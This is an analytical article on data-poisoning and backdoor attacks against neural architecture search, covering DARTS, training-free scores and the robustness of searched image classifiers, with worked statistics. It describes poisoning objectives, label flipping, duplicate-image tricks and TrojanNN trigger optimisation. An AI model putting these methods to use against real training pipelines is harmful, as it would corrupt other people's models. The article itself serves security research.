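The victim's supernet starts untrained and changes throughout the search, so an image that pushes the search towards pooling at the end may push it towards convolutions near the beginning. Coalson and colleagues first tried a single supernet trained for 50 passes over the data, then an ensemble of six, trained for 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes, to account for these changes. They took the idea of an ensemble from Huang and colleagues, who used 24 surrogates. To save computation, Coalson and colleagues left out other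 parts of the earlier attacks, including the unrolled training steps.

### What happened to the search

Coalson and colleagues compared their poison with two cruder kinds of corruption: Gaussian noise, which changes the pixels at random within the same bound of 16, and random label flipping, which replaces the labels with wrong ones. In each case they searched on the corrupted data and retrained on clean data, to isolate the effect on the architecture. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

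| Corruption of the search data | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored attack, one supernet | 97.03 ± 0.20 | 97.26 ± 0.16 | 97.12 ± 0.11 |
| Tailored attack, six supernets | 97.07 ± 0.06 | 97.07 ± 0.18 | 97.18 ± 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 97.15 ± 0.19 | 97.19 ± 0.04 | 97.06 ± 0.09 |
| Random label flipping | 97.05 ± 0.09 | 96.20 ± 0.46 | 96.37 ± 0.47 |

The tailored attack did no better than noise. Its six results average 97.12%, and the three noise results average 97.13%. Neither a tenfold increase in the budget nor the larger ensemble made a visible difference.

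Label flipping did real damage at 5%:

$$\text{search gain on clean data} = 97.20 - 96.88 = 0.32$$

$$\text{search gain after 5\% flipping} = 96.20 - 96.88 = -0.68$$

Flipping lowered the result by 1.00 point, about three times what the search had gained, so a victim would have done better to pick an architecture at random. At 10%, the drop was 0.83 points, which left the result 0.51 points below random choice. At 1%, the drop was 0.15 points, nearly half of the search gain.

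Five runs is a small sample, and some of these differences are about as large as the spread between runs. The intervals below come from the published means and standard deviations, using Welch's method for samples with unequal spread.

| Difference in accuracy | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean search minus random choice | 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Clean search minus search with 1% flipping | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
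| Clean search minus search with 5% flipping | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.56 |
| Random choice minus search with 5% flipping | 0.68 | 0.11 to 1.25 |
| Random choice minus search with 10% flipping | 0.51 | −0.07 to 1.09 |

Flipping at 5% clearly does harm, and it probably leaves the search worse than random choice. The effect of 1% flipping could be chance. The apparent recovery between 5% and 10% is probably chance too, since it is far smaller than the spread between runs. The intervals also treat the runs as independent. Coalson and colleagues fixed the random seed to reduce variation, so a victim using a fresh seed might see a wider spread.

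The random baseline is the least reliable figure because it comes from only five architectures. Yang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 97.03% across their 214. Against that baseline, DARTS gained only 0.17 points on clean data and fell 0.83 points below random choice when 5% of the labels were flipped. The average architecture found after 5% flipping, at 96.20%, was about as bad as the worst of the 214. The two groups may have trained their networks slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A search that had merely stopped working would return a roughly average architecture, so the flipped labels must have steered this one towards bad designs.

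The same statistics limit what anyone can conclude from the tailored attack's failure. Over all six settings, accuracy was 0.08 points lower than with clean search, with a 95% interval for the drop from −0.09 to 0.25. This rules out a large effect on accuracy, but a drop of 0.25 points would still remove more than three quarters of the small gain that DARTS provides.

Coalson and colleagues drew the worst normal cell that each kind of corruption produced. The cells from the tailored attack and from noise still had three to five convolutions and no pooling. The cell from random label flipping had one convolution, and all its other connections were skip connections. Random label flipping therefore came much closer to the attacker's target than the tailored attack did.

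### Why wrong labels remove convolutions

Simon, Koniusz and colleagues (2021) saw the same shift in DARTS with much heavier label noise. In *Towards a Robust Differentiable Architecture Search under Label Noise*, they gave half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and counted the operations in the normal cells from five searches. DARTS chose many more operations without trainable parameters, such as skip connections and pooling, than it did on clean labels. They argue that a network with fewer filters has less capacity to memorise wrong labels, so the search lowers its loss by giving up capacity. Coalson and colleagues similarly suggest that a skip connection is less likely to add further error when images and labels contradict each other.

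The effect on accuracy is less consistent. In *On Robustness of Neural Architecture Search Under Label Noise*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2020) ran DARTS with 60% wrong labels and then trained the chosen architectures on clean data. Searching with clean labels led to 96.98% accuracy. Accuracy was 95.42% when only the data used to fit the weights had wrong labels, 96.22% when only the data used to fit $\alpha$ did, and 96.69% when both did.

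These results do not fit easily with a simple rule that more noise does more harm. Corrupting both parts of the data lowered accuracy by 0.29 points, less than corrupting either part alone. The drop was also less than a third of the one Coalson and colleagues measured with one twelfth as many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues report no standard deviations for these figures and regard the four architectures as comparable, since nearly every architecture in the DARTS space performs well after clean training. They also split the data differently, using 45,000 images for the weights and 5,000 for $\alpha$. All three noisy searches did worse than the clean one, which matches the direction of the effect in Coalson and colleagues' results, but its size remains uncertain.

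Part of the cause may be the loss function. Chen and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can rank architectures differently on noisy and clean labels, whereas plain error rates keep the same order, given enough data, when the flips are uniformly random. A small calculation shows how 5% of wrong labels could reverse a ranking. Suppose that a confident network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and a cautious network gives it 0.90, and that both divide the remainder equally among the other nine classes. On a correctly labelled image, the confident network's loss is $-\ln 0.99 = 0.010$ and the cautious network's is 0.105. On a mislabelled image, the losses are 6.80 and 4.50. With 5% of the labels wrong, the averages are

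$$\text{confident: } 0.95 \times 0.010 + 0.05 \times 6.80 = 0.350$$

$$\text{cautious: } 0.95 \times 0.105 + 0.05 \times 4.50 = 0.325$$

The cautious network now has the lower loss, although both networks assign every image to the same class. With 1% of the labels wrong, the confident network still has the lower loss, at 0.078 against 0.149. In this example the order changes at about 4%. The threshold depends on the probabilities chosen, but the example shows how DARTS could select a cell with fewer filters, which is less able to fit the training images sharply.

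### A robust search or a weak attack?

Coalson and colleagues call DARTS surprisingly robust to their clean-label attack and offer two explanations. The first is that the poison overfits the weights of the six supernets used to make it, so it has little effect on the victim's supernet. Huang and colleagues overcame the same problem with a much larger ensemble, so six supernets may have been too few.

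However, going from one supernet to six brought no improvement, and Geiping and colleagues found that ensembles added only a modest gain to gradient matching, which often works with a single surrogate. A direct test would be to apply the poison to new supernets and check whether it still pushes their architecture parameters away from convolutions. Overfitting is the cause if the poison works on the original supernets but not on new ones, while the problem lies in the search that follows if it works on both. The preprint measures only the accuracy of the final architecture, which cannot distinguish between these two causes.

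The second explanation is that the attacker's aim conflicts with the victim's. A network can learn to call one particular otter a dog and still classify every training image correctly, so a targeted attack and ordinary training can both succeed. The attack on DARTS has no such room, since the clean images call for convolutions and the poison calls for their removal. If $p$ is the poisoned fraction, the average gradient on an architecture parameter is

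$$g = (1-p)\, g_{\text{clean}} + p\, g_{\text{poison}}$$

If a fraction $p$ of the data is poisoned, the poison reverses the direction of the overall average gradient only if its own average gradient is opposite to the clean one and more than $(1-p)/p$ times as large. That factor is 99 when 1% of the data is poisoned, 19 at 5% and 9 at 10%.

Being outnumbered can't be the full explanation, because flipped labels were equally outnumbered and still changed the search. The two kinds of poison also differ in the size of their gradients. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the network's score for a class is the predicted probability minus 1 if that class is the label, and the predicted probability itself if it isn't. When a network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the derivative for that class's score has a magnitude of 0.01 if the image is labelled correctly and 0.99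 if it is mislabelled. One mislabelled image can therefore match 99 clean ones at the output layer. A clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so its gradient shrinks as the supernet learns to classify it. This supports the second explanation, but it attributes the weakness to the clean-label restriction as much as to the opposed aims.

The conflict also varies from edge to edge. The poison is unlikely to change which operation is chosen where clean images strongly favour a convolution. It is more likely to do so where the candidate operations are nearly tied and the clean gradients may be near zero on average.

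The failure is therefore better evidence that this attack is weak than that DARTS is robust. Random wrong labels disrupted the same search, on the same data and with the same 5% budget, so DARTS does not resist corrupted data in general. The result is still some evidence that clean-label attacks are not easy, because the attacker knew the algorithm and the search space and could alter up to 5,000 images. But failed attacks have misled researchers before. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers who failed to poison deep networks in 2017 judged them more resilient than other learning algorithms. Three years later, MetaPoison succeeded against networks trained from scratch.

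### What a stronger attack would need

The attack could be improved by accounting for the poison's effect on the weights. Coalson and colleagues made their images against supernets with fixed weights, and their objective concerns only the gradients for $\alpha$. In a DARTS search with a random split, however, about half of the poisoned images go into the data that trains the weights, a role they were not optimised for. Unrolling a few search steps, as MetaPoison does with training steps, would let the attacker design images for both roles. Metagradients would extend this to the complete run, which in DARTS is about 19,500 alternating updates of $\alpha$ and the weights.

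The objective could also be better targeted. It sums the gradients over all edges, so the attack can lower its loss on edges where the convolution's lead is too large to overturn. It also rewards a higher weight for "zero", which DARTS ignores when it picks the operation for an edge. A better objective would compare the leading convolution with its closest competitor and concentrate on edges where the two are nearly tied. Skip connections may be easier to promote than pooling, since differentiable search tends to favour them even on clean data, but the resulting architecture is less harmful. The cells full of skip connections that followed label flipping lowered accuracy by about a point, whereas the pooling cells from anti-search lowered it by nearly four.

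Even a more effective attack would be hard to detect without a better experiment. Suppose the poison removed half of the search gain, or 0.16 points, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.17. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a researcher would need about 18 searches on clean data and 18 on poisoned data, each followed by 600 passes of training. The loss would be easier to detect in a search space with larger differences between architectures. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) describes a redesigned space in which the three best search methods beat random sampling by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, compared with less than half a point in earlier studies of the original space. Losing half of that gain would lower accuracy by 0.65 points, which a researcher could detect with five runs if accuracy varied no more between runs than it does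 in the original space.

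## How vulnerability differs between search methods, and what transfers

In their 2024 preprint, Coalson and colleagues tested only DARTS, which may be a poor guide to other search algorithms. They supposed that algorithms built on DARTS would be robust too, but their own explanation of the result weakens that inference. If the attack failed because the poison overfitted the supernets used to make it, the experiment measured the quality of that poison, and an attacker who made new poison against a newer algorithm might do better.

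### Three meanings of transfer

Whether results carry over from one search to another depends on what is supposed to transfer.

The 2024 experiments give little reason to expect that images made to poison a DARTS supernet would also work against another kind of search, such as an evolutionary one. The tailored images were designed to change the gradients of the architecture parameters $\alpha$, and evolutionary and training-free searches have no such parameters. The images could harm those searches only through a side effect, such as worse weights in some candidates. They also did no better than random noise against DARTS itself, so the experiments did not establish a tailored effect that could transfer.

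One type of corruption might harm several searches even if no single set of poisoned images does. Random label flipping needs no surrogate model, so a researcher can apply the same procedure to any search that uses labels and attribute differences in damage to the searches.

An architecture found on one dataset might work well on another. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they used the cell they had found on CIFAR-10 for ImageNet. A bad architecture found on a poisoned dataset can do harm wherever people reuse it, but users can also protect themselves by searching on a dataset they trust and then training the resulting architecture on the data they need.

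### Four algorithms under the same attacks

Coalson and colleagues tested the second and third kinds of transfer in the journal version of the study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. They evaluated four existing search algorithms, chosen to represent different approaches, against four poisoning attacks, one of them designed for architecture search. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes instead of ten.

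Coalson and colleagues found that searches that train networks were the least robust to poisoning, which they attribute to the searches' reliance on data. Training-free searches were the most robust, but the architectures they found performed about as well as random picks from the search space. The study compared only four algorithms, so each finding about a family of methods is based on very few examples.

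They also found that a search can still produce architectures with improved accuracy when run on unrelated data such as MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. This helps explain why slight pixel changes do so little. If a search can find a useful architecture for photographs from images of digits, the result can't depend much on the details of the photographs. The comparison is inexact because an attacker's pixel changes, unlike MNIST, are designed to mislead the search.

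The MNIST result is harder to reconcile with the effect of wrong labels. Replacing every image still allowed an improvement, while replacing 5% of the labels in the 2024 experiments left DARTS below random choice. One difference is that MNIST's labels match its images. A network that learns to recognise digits needs filters that detect edges and shapes, much as a network for photographs does, so a search on MNIST can still favour convolutions. No useful filter can account for wrongly labelled examples.

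### Why training makes a search more vulnerable

Training magnifies wrong labels. Once a network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the derivative for the labelled class has a magnitude of about 1 on a mislabelled image and 0.01 on a correctly labelled one. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled images contribute

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.84$$

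or 84% of the total magnitude. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 produces a derivative of magnitude 0.9 for the labelled class, whether the label is right or wrong. The mislabelled images then contribute only their 5% share. A real supernet is less confident than 0.99 on many images, so the first figure is an extreme case, but the contrast grows as training proceeds.

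Searches that train networks also differ in how they use the results. DARTS follows the gradient of the loss, so a few mislabelled images with large gradients can dominate a step. An evolutionary search compares candidates by validation accuracy, which counts each image once however confident the network was. If a fraction $p$ of the validation labels in a ten-class problem changes to a random wrong class, a candidate with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

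$$a' = (1-p)\,a + \frac{p\,(1-a)}{9}$$

The second term counts the images for which the candidate's mistake matches the wrong label. The difference between two candidates is multiplied by $1 - 10p/9$, or 0.944 when $p$ is 5%. A true gap of 0.30 points becomes 0.28, so the better candidate still leads on average. An evolutionary search should therefore be less vulnerable than DARTS to flipped validation labels. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, or flipped labels in the training half, which could still change the order because some architectures memorise them more readily than others.

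### What data a training-free score uses

Training-free methods also differ from one another. *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (2024) divides 13 common scores into those that use no data from the target task and a larger group that use some, mostly a single small batch. The attacker's options depend on the score's formula, as three well-known scores show.

SynFlow uses no images at all, as *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) notes. It measures how strongly signals can flow through the network's connections. For a plain stack of layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, it replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in a list of ones, and adds up the outputs:

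$$R = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\, |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\, \mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{\theta} |\theta| \, \frac{\partial R}{\partial |\theta|}$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the individual weights. The formula uses no images or labels, so poisoning the dataset cannot change the score.

NASWOT uses images but not labels. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive input forward and turn a negative one into zero. Each image therefore produces a pattern of active and inactive units. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, describe the NASWOT score as a measure of how distinctly an untrained network separates its inputs. The score is

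$$\text{score} = \log \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = N - d(c_i, c_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of ReLU units, $c_i$ is the pattern for image $i$, and $d$ counts the units on which two patterns differ. Take two images and a network with four units. If the patterns differ on one unit, the determinant is $4 \times 4 - 3 \times 3 = 7$. If they differ on two units, it is $4 \times 4 - 2 \times 2 = 12$, so the second network scores higher.

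Flipping labels cannot affect NASWOT, but altering images can. A small pixel change switches only those units whose input was already close to zero. Duplicates would be more disruptive, because two identical images give $K$ two identical rows, which makes its determinant zero and the logarithm minus infinity for every architecture. If an attacker replaced 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with copies of one picture, a random batch of 128 would contain at least two copies about 37% of the time. The victim would notice that every score was minus infinity and could draw another batch. Near-copies would be harder to notice, but they would lower every candidate's score, and it isn't clear that they would change the ranking.

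SNIP uses both images and labels. It gives each weight a score that approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed, as *NEAR* (2024) explains. Adding up the scores gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\theta} \left| \theta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} \right|$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ the average loss on the batch. Both altered images and wrong labels can change this sum. A wrong label mostly changes the direction of an image's gradient, since an untrained network is about equally unsure of every class. It can still affect the total when gradients from different images add up or cancel, but it has no special leverage.

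Small batches also limit the attacker. If a search scores every candidate on one random batch of 64 images and 1% of the data is poisoned, the batch contains no poison in 53% of cases. With 5% poisoned, it contains about three poisoned images on average. This protection depends on chance, because any poisoned images in the batch affect every candidate's score. DARTS, by contrast, passes over its entire search data 50 times, so the search uses every poisoned image.

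The table compares seven scores on NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that records the trained accuracy of 15,625 architectures. The last column gives each score's Spearman rank correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the architectures in the same order as their accuracy, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The correlations come from *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

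| Score | Data used | Altered images can change it | Wrong labels can change it | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs (number of arithmetic operations) | None | No | No | 0.799 |
| SynFlow | None | No | No | 0.758 |
| InTrain | Random noise and random labels | No | No | 0.857 |
| NASWOT | Images | Yes | No | 0.762 |
| TE-NAS | Images | Yes | No | 0.722 |
| SNIP | Images and labels | Yes | Yes | 0.591 |
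| ZiCo | Images and labels | Yes | Yes | 0.802 |

Using the victim's data brings no clear advantage. Zhou and colleagues compute InTrain from 64 synthetic images whose pixels are random numbers, with labels also drawn at random, and it has the highest correlation in the table. InTrain combines two measurements: how evenly the gradient spreads across the parameters, and how many independent directions each layer's activations occupy. The second uses the participation ratio,

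$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while a single non-zero variance gives 1. The inputs have to vary for this to work, and Zhou and colleagues advise against images made entirely of ones, but they don't have to show anything.

A score computed without real data isn't necessarily a good one. The Zen-score also uses random inputs, as *GreenFactory* (2025) describes, but its correlation in the same comparison was only 0.103.

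A more direct test of data dependence keeps the score fixed and changes the inputs. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for a score that measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Replacing real images with pure noise lowered the rank correlation on CIFAR-10 by 0.027, from 0.811 to 0.784. An attacker could in principle design images that do more harm than noise, but would control only a few of the images in the batch.

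Other choices mattered far more than noise. When Jing and colleagues drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution instead of a more usual one, the correlation fell from 0.543 to 0.106 for GraSP, another score that uses labels, and from 0.593 to 0.518 for SNIP. These results suggest that someone able to edit the search code could do more damage by changing one line than a data poisoner could by adding noise.

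### Searching without correct labels

Researchers had studied how much architecture search needs labels before anyone tested it with poisoned data. *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) replaced the usual classification task with tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, such as identifying how an image has been rotated. One set of experiments trained sampled architectures with and without labels, and the two rankings of the architectures correlated highly. Another ran complete searches without labels and found architectures that performed competitively with those from ordinary searches.

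An attacker cannot flip human labels in a search that uses none, but could still corrupt the task the search trains on. If the task is to identify rotations, the attacker could add upside-down photographs, which the software would treat as unrotated and so give the wrong rotation labels. A person checking the class labels would find nothing wrong, because "frog" is still the correct label for an upside-down frog. The 2020 study did not test such an attack, but it suggested that a meaningful task matters, so corrupting the task might harm the search.

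*Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels* (2021) argued that success without human labels doesn't prove labels unnecessary, because the replacement tasks still provide supervision. It trained the supernet on random labels instead, and the search still worked. The method chooses architectures by the angle between a candidate's weights before and after training, which it uses as a sign of how readily the candidate learns, rather than by how well the candidate predicts the labels.

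Random labels do not always ruin a search. In DARTS, they change the loss that the search minimizes, which can lead it to drop convolutions. When a search instead scores architectures by how training proceeds, it uses labels mainly to produce gradients. If a search uses random labels by design, an attacker gains nothing by flipping the original labels but can still attack the images.

Differentiable search may also need much less data than it normally receives. *β-DARTS++* (2023) reports that the search still performs well on greatly reduced data when a regularisation penalty restrains the architecture parameters. The experiments used clean data, so they don't show that the penalty protects against poisoning. But they suggest that a small set of carefully checked images could be enough for the search, even when checking the whole training set is impractical.

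### Is robustness worth anything without a search gain?

A program that picks an architecture at random without reading the dataset is perfectly robust to data poisoning, but its expected search gain is zero. If a training-free search does no better than this program, its robustness has little value, because the user could have had the same protection without searching.

Whether training-free search is that weak depends on the search space and on how people use the scores. Touayouch and colleagues ranked all the architectures in NAS-Bench-201 by a score, trained the top 200, and counted how many of the true best 100 were among them. On CIFAR-10, random selection found 1.4 on average, NASWOT found none, and SynFlow found 22. SynFlow's top 200 also included an architecture with essentially the best accuracy in the space.

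NASWOT's failure is surprising because its overall rank correlation, 0.775, was the highest of the 13 scores in that comparison. Touayouch and colleagues point out that a score can order most of a search space well and still be uninformative near the top. In relative terms, the best of NASWOT's 200 architectures was 0.91% below the best in the space, while the best of 200 random ones was 0.66% below. Label flipping could not have changed NASWOT's ranking, but a user who relied on that ranking would have ended up with a slightly worse architecture than one using random search.

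SynFlow did much better, but with either score the procedure is no longer training-free, because the user has to train the 200 candidates and compare their validation accuracies. Poison can influence that comparison. SynFlow's ranking still limits the damage, since the attacker can only affect the choice among the 200. If most of them are good, even a corrupted final choice will be acceptable.

The search space also matters. NAS-Bench-201 includes cells in which every operation is "zero", which pass nothing forward, so a score can beat a random pick just by avoiding the worst designs. In the DARTS space, where almost every random architecture does well, avoiding bad designs helps little. Jing and colleagues found that NASWOT's correlation fell from 0.779 on NAS-Bench-201 to about 0.41 on NAS-Bench-101, an older benchmark with 423,000 architectures. SNIP's correlation became negative, so a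 user who followed it would have tended to choose worse architectures even without an attack.

Published accuracy figures don't show whether InTrain chooses better networks than random selection would. Zhou and colleagues used InTrain to guide an evolutionary search and reached 79.9% on ImageNet with a network of 607 million operations, against 73.3% for a DARTS network of similar size. The two methods searched different spaces, and the comparison includes no random architectures from InTrain's space. Much of the difference could come from better building blocks in that space, which would help a randomly chosen network just as much.

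For a user choosing between a vulnerable search and a random pick, the decision depends on how likely corruption is. DARTS gained 0.32 points over random choice on clean data in the 2024 experiments, and 5% label flipping lowered its accuracy by one point. If $q$ is the probability that the search data contain that much flipping, the expected gain is

$$0.32\,(1-q) - 0.68\,q = 0.32 - q$$

so DARTS is the better choice as long as $q$ is below about 32%. With the larger random sample that Yang and colleagues trained, the clean gain is only 0.17 points and the threshold falls to 17%. Both figures inherit the uncertainty of experiments with five runs, and they leave out the cost of the search, which a random pick avoids.

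## Whether searched architectures are easier to poison than hand-designed ones

Poison can also do harm after the search has ended. Coalson and colleagues poisoned the search data and then trained the chosen architecture on clean data. In a study presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, Pang and colleagues instead took finished architectures and poisoned the final training. If searched networks fare worse than hand-designed ones in such a test, using architecture search adds risk even when the search data are clean.

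### Random wrong labels

The comparison covered seven hand-designed networks, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and ten search methods that build networks by stacking cells. Nine of these methods, including DARTS and the evolutionary method AmoebaNet, search for an architecture, while the tenth picks one at random from the search space. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32, which contains images from 60 ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

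Pang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to as much as 40% of the training data and measured

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean training}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{poisoned training}}$$

The searched networks lost more accuracy on average than the hand-designed ones, and the gap widened as the poisoned fraction grew. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels flipped, the gap was about 4 points.

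How much this matters to a user depends on where each group started. Averaging the clean accuracies that Pang and colleagues list for each network gives these figures, in per cent:

| Dataset | Seven hand-designed networks | Ten search methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.43 | 96.94 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 79.65 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet32 | 69.60 | 74.90 | 5.30 |

On CIFAR-100, searched networks are only slightly more accurate than hand-designed ones on clean data, so losing an extra 4 points to poisoning, about nine times their average advantage, would leave them clearly worse. On ImageNet32, their advantage on clean data is more than 5 points, so they could lose more accuracy than the hand-designed networks and still be more accurate.

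Part of the 4-point gap could be a difference in how quickly the networks train. Pang and colleagues trained the networks in the table for 600 passes over the data but set the poisoning experiment to 50. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, note that many methods for noisy data assume that networks fit the correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. If so, a network that trains quickly may have memorised more wrong labels by pass 50, and a slower one might catch up by pass 600.

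The results are also averages over each family, and in groups this small a single network can shift the average. If one of the seven hand-designed networks lost 14 points less than the other six, it would lower the group's average loss by 2 points. The ten methods are not independent tests, since they use similar cells and operations. The experiment only flipped labels at random, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who chooses which labels to change or who alters images and leaves the labels correct.

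### Backdoors

For backdoors, Pang and colleagues used an attack called TrojanNN, which optimises the trigger $r$ and the model's weights $w$ together:

$$\min_{r,\,w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \ell(f_w(x),\, y) + \lambda\, \ell(f_w(x + r),\, t)\, \big]$$

The first term keeps ordinary inputs correctly classified. The second pushes any input with the trigger, here a faint 3-by-3-pixel patch, towards the attacker's class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker starts from a working model and changes its weights, which requires far more access than adding images to a dataset. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who distributes a tampered model better than it represents an outsider who poisons training data.

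On all three datasets, the attack worked better on the searched networks than on the hand-designed ones. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded almost every time on most of the searched networks, while their clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The gap in success rates between the two groups was largest when the attacker built the trigger around a single neuron, and smaller when the attacker used four neurons.

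Most searched networks were about equally vulnerable, but the randomly chosen architectures did not fit this pattern. Random architectures are a useful control because they use the same operations and template as searched ones. Pang and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the particular architectures that searches select. For label flipping, however, they report only the family average, which counts random selection among the searched networks, so the same check isn't possible.

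### Why fast training might make poisoning easier

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to a shortcut in the search. Training every candidate to completion takes too much computation, so most methods judge candidates early, which favors networks that learn quickly. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) supports this part of their explanation with experiments showing that wide, shallow cells converge faster, which would explain why searches choose them. The depth of a cell is the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output. The nine searched cells that Pang and colleagues examined had an average depth of just under three, and each had at least one skip connection.

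They then link fast training to two properties. The first is a smooth loss, which they define by a constant $L$ such that, for any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(w')\| \le L\, \|w - w'\|$$

A small $L$ means the gradient changes slowly, so it remains accurate over a longer step. For a network with one weight and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, the gradient is $cw$ and $L$ equals $c$, so a shallow bowl is smoother than a steep one. Since $L$ is hard to measure in a real network, Pang and colleagues plotted the loss around the trained weights in two random directions. The surface was flatter for DARTS and ENAS, another search method, than for ResNet and DenseNet.

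The second property is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the variance of that estimate $g$ is

$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 \,\big]$$

When gradient variance is low, the gradient for each batch points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the whole dataset. Before training, the variance was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew in the searched networks but barely changed in the hand-designed ones.

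A convergence bound connects these properties to poisoning. Pang and colleagues take it from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. For $T$ training steps of sizes $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_T$, they write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\bar{w}) - \mathcal{L}(w^*)\big] \le \frac{\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t \eta_t^2}{\sum_t \big(2\eta_t - L\eta_t^2\big)}$$

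Here $w_0$ is the starting point, $w^*$ is a local optimum and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the gradient variance. The output $\bar{w}$ is drawn at random from the weights during training, with step $t$ chosen with probability proportional to $2\eta_t - L\eta_t^2$. Suppose the squared distance to the optimum is 100, $L$ is 10, and training takes 1,000 steps of size 0.025. With $\sigma^2 = 100$, the right-hand side is $162.5/43.75 \approx 3.7$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it falls to about 2.3, and a smaller $L$ also lowers it.

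A smooth network with steady gradients should come closer to the best possible fit to its training data. Pang and colleagues argue that when some training labels are wrong, a network that fits more closely learns more of the wrong labels, which lowers its test accuracy.

### Testing the explanation

As stated, the bound is not valid for deep networks. The loss $\cos w$ is a counterexample. Its gradient satisfies the smoothness condition with $L = 1$ but is zero at $w_0 = 0$, the top of a hill. If training starts there without noise, the weight never moves, and the loss stays 2 above its value at the optimum, $w^* = \pi$. With steps of 0.5, the right-hand side of the bound after seven steps is $\pi^2/(7 \times 0.75) \approx 1.9$, which is below the actual gap of 2. This cannot happen with a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, but deep networks don't have convex losses. The bound can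 still illustrate why smoothness and low variance help training, but it does not prove that searched networks fit poisoned data more closely.

There is a larger gap between fitting the training data and losing test accuracy. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$$

A network usually does better on new images when it fits the correct labels and worse when it fits the wrong ones. The bound covers only the total fit to both kinds of label. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a network that memorises everything matches 100% of its training labels, one that learns the true class of every image matches 80%, and one that has learned little might match 50%. The network that matches 80% has the best test accuracy, so a closer fit to the training labels can go with either more harm or less.

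Poisoning may also increase variance that was low on clean data. In the earlier example of a network that is 99% confident, the derivative for the labelled class had a magnitude of 0.01 with a correct label and 0.99 with a wrong one. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the variance of that derivative rises from zero to $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.98^2 \approx 0.15$. The $\sigma^2$ in the bound has to include this variance from the flipped labels.

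Experiments with a different optimiser also cast doubt on the idea that flatness makes networks easier to poison. *SAMPa* (2024) includes tests of sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. With 20% random wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained this way reached 92.20% accuracy, compared with 88.65% under ordinary gradient descent. With clean labels the two were almost equal, at 94.36% and 94.22%. These tests changed the optimiser and kept the architecture, so they don't refute the claim about searched networks. But Pang and colleagues also measured flatness around the trained weights, and in their results greater flatness of this kind was associated with more damage.

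Li and colleagues instead argue that a network withstands wrong labels better when its architecture suits the true task more than it suits the noise. To measure this, they train a network on noisy labels, then fit a linear classifier to its internal features using a few clean examples. Some networks with large test errors had still learned useful features. A searched network might therefore lose more accuracy than ResNet and still be easier to repair.

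### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

If shallow cells and skip connections cause the weakness, changing them should reduce it. Pang and colleagues built three variants of DARTS: one with a deeper cell, one with 3-by-3 convolutions in place of skip connections, and one with both changes. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Evasion means altering an image at test time to fool a finished model, and the evasion figures are for the hardest version, in which the attacker tries to make the model predict the class it originally gave the lowest probability.

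| Network | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor (points) | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 99.9% | 2.7 | 86.7% |
| Deeper cell | 90.4% | 4.6 | 72.7% |
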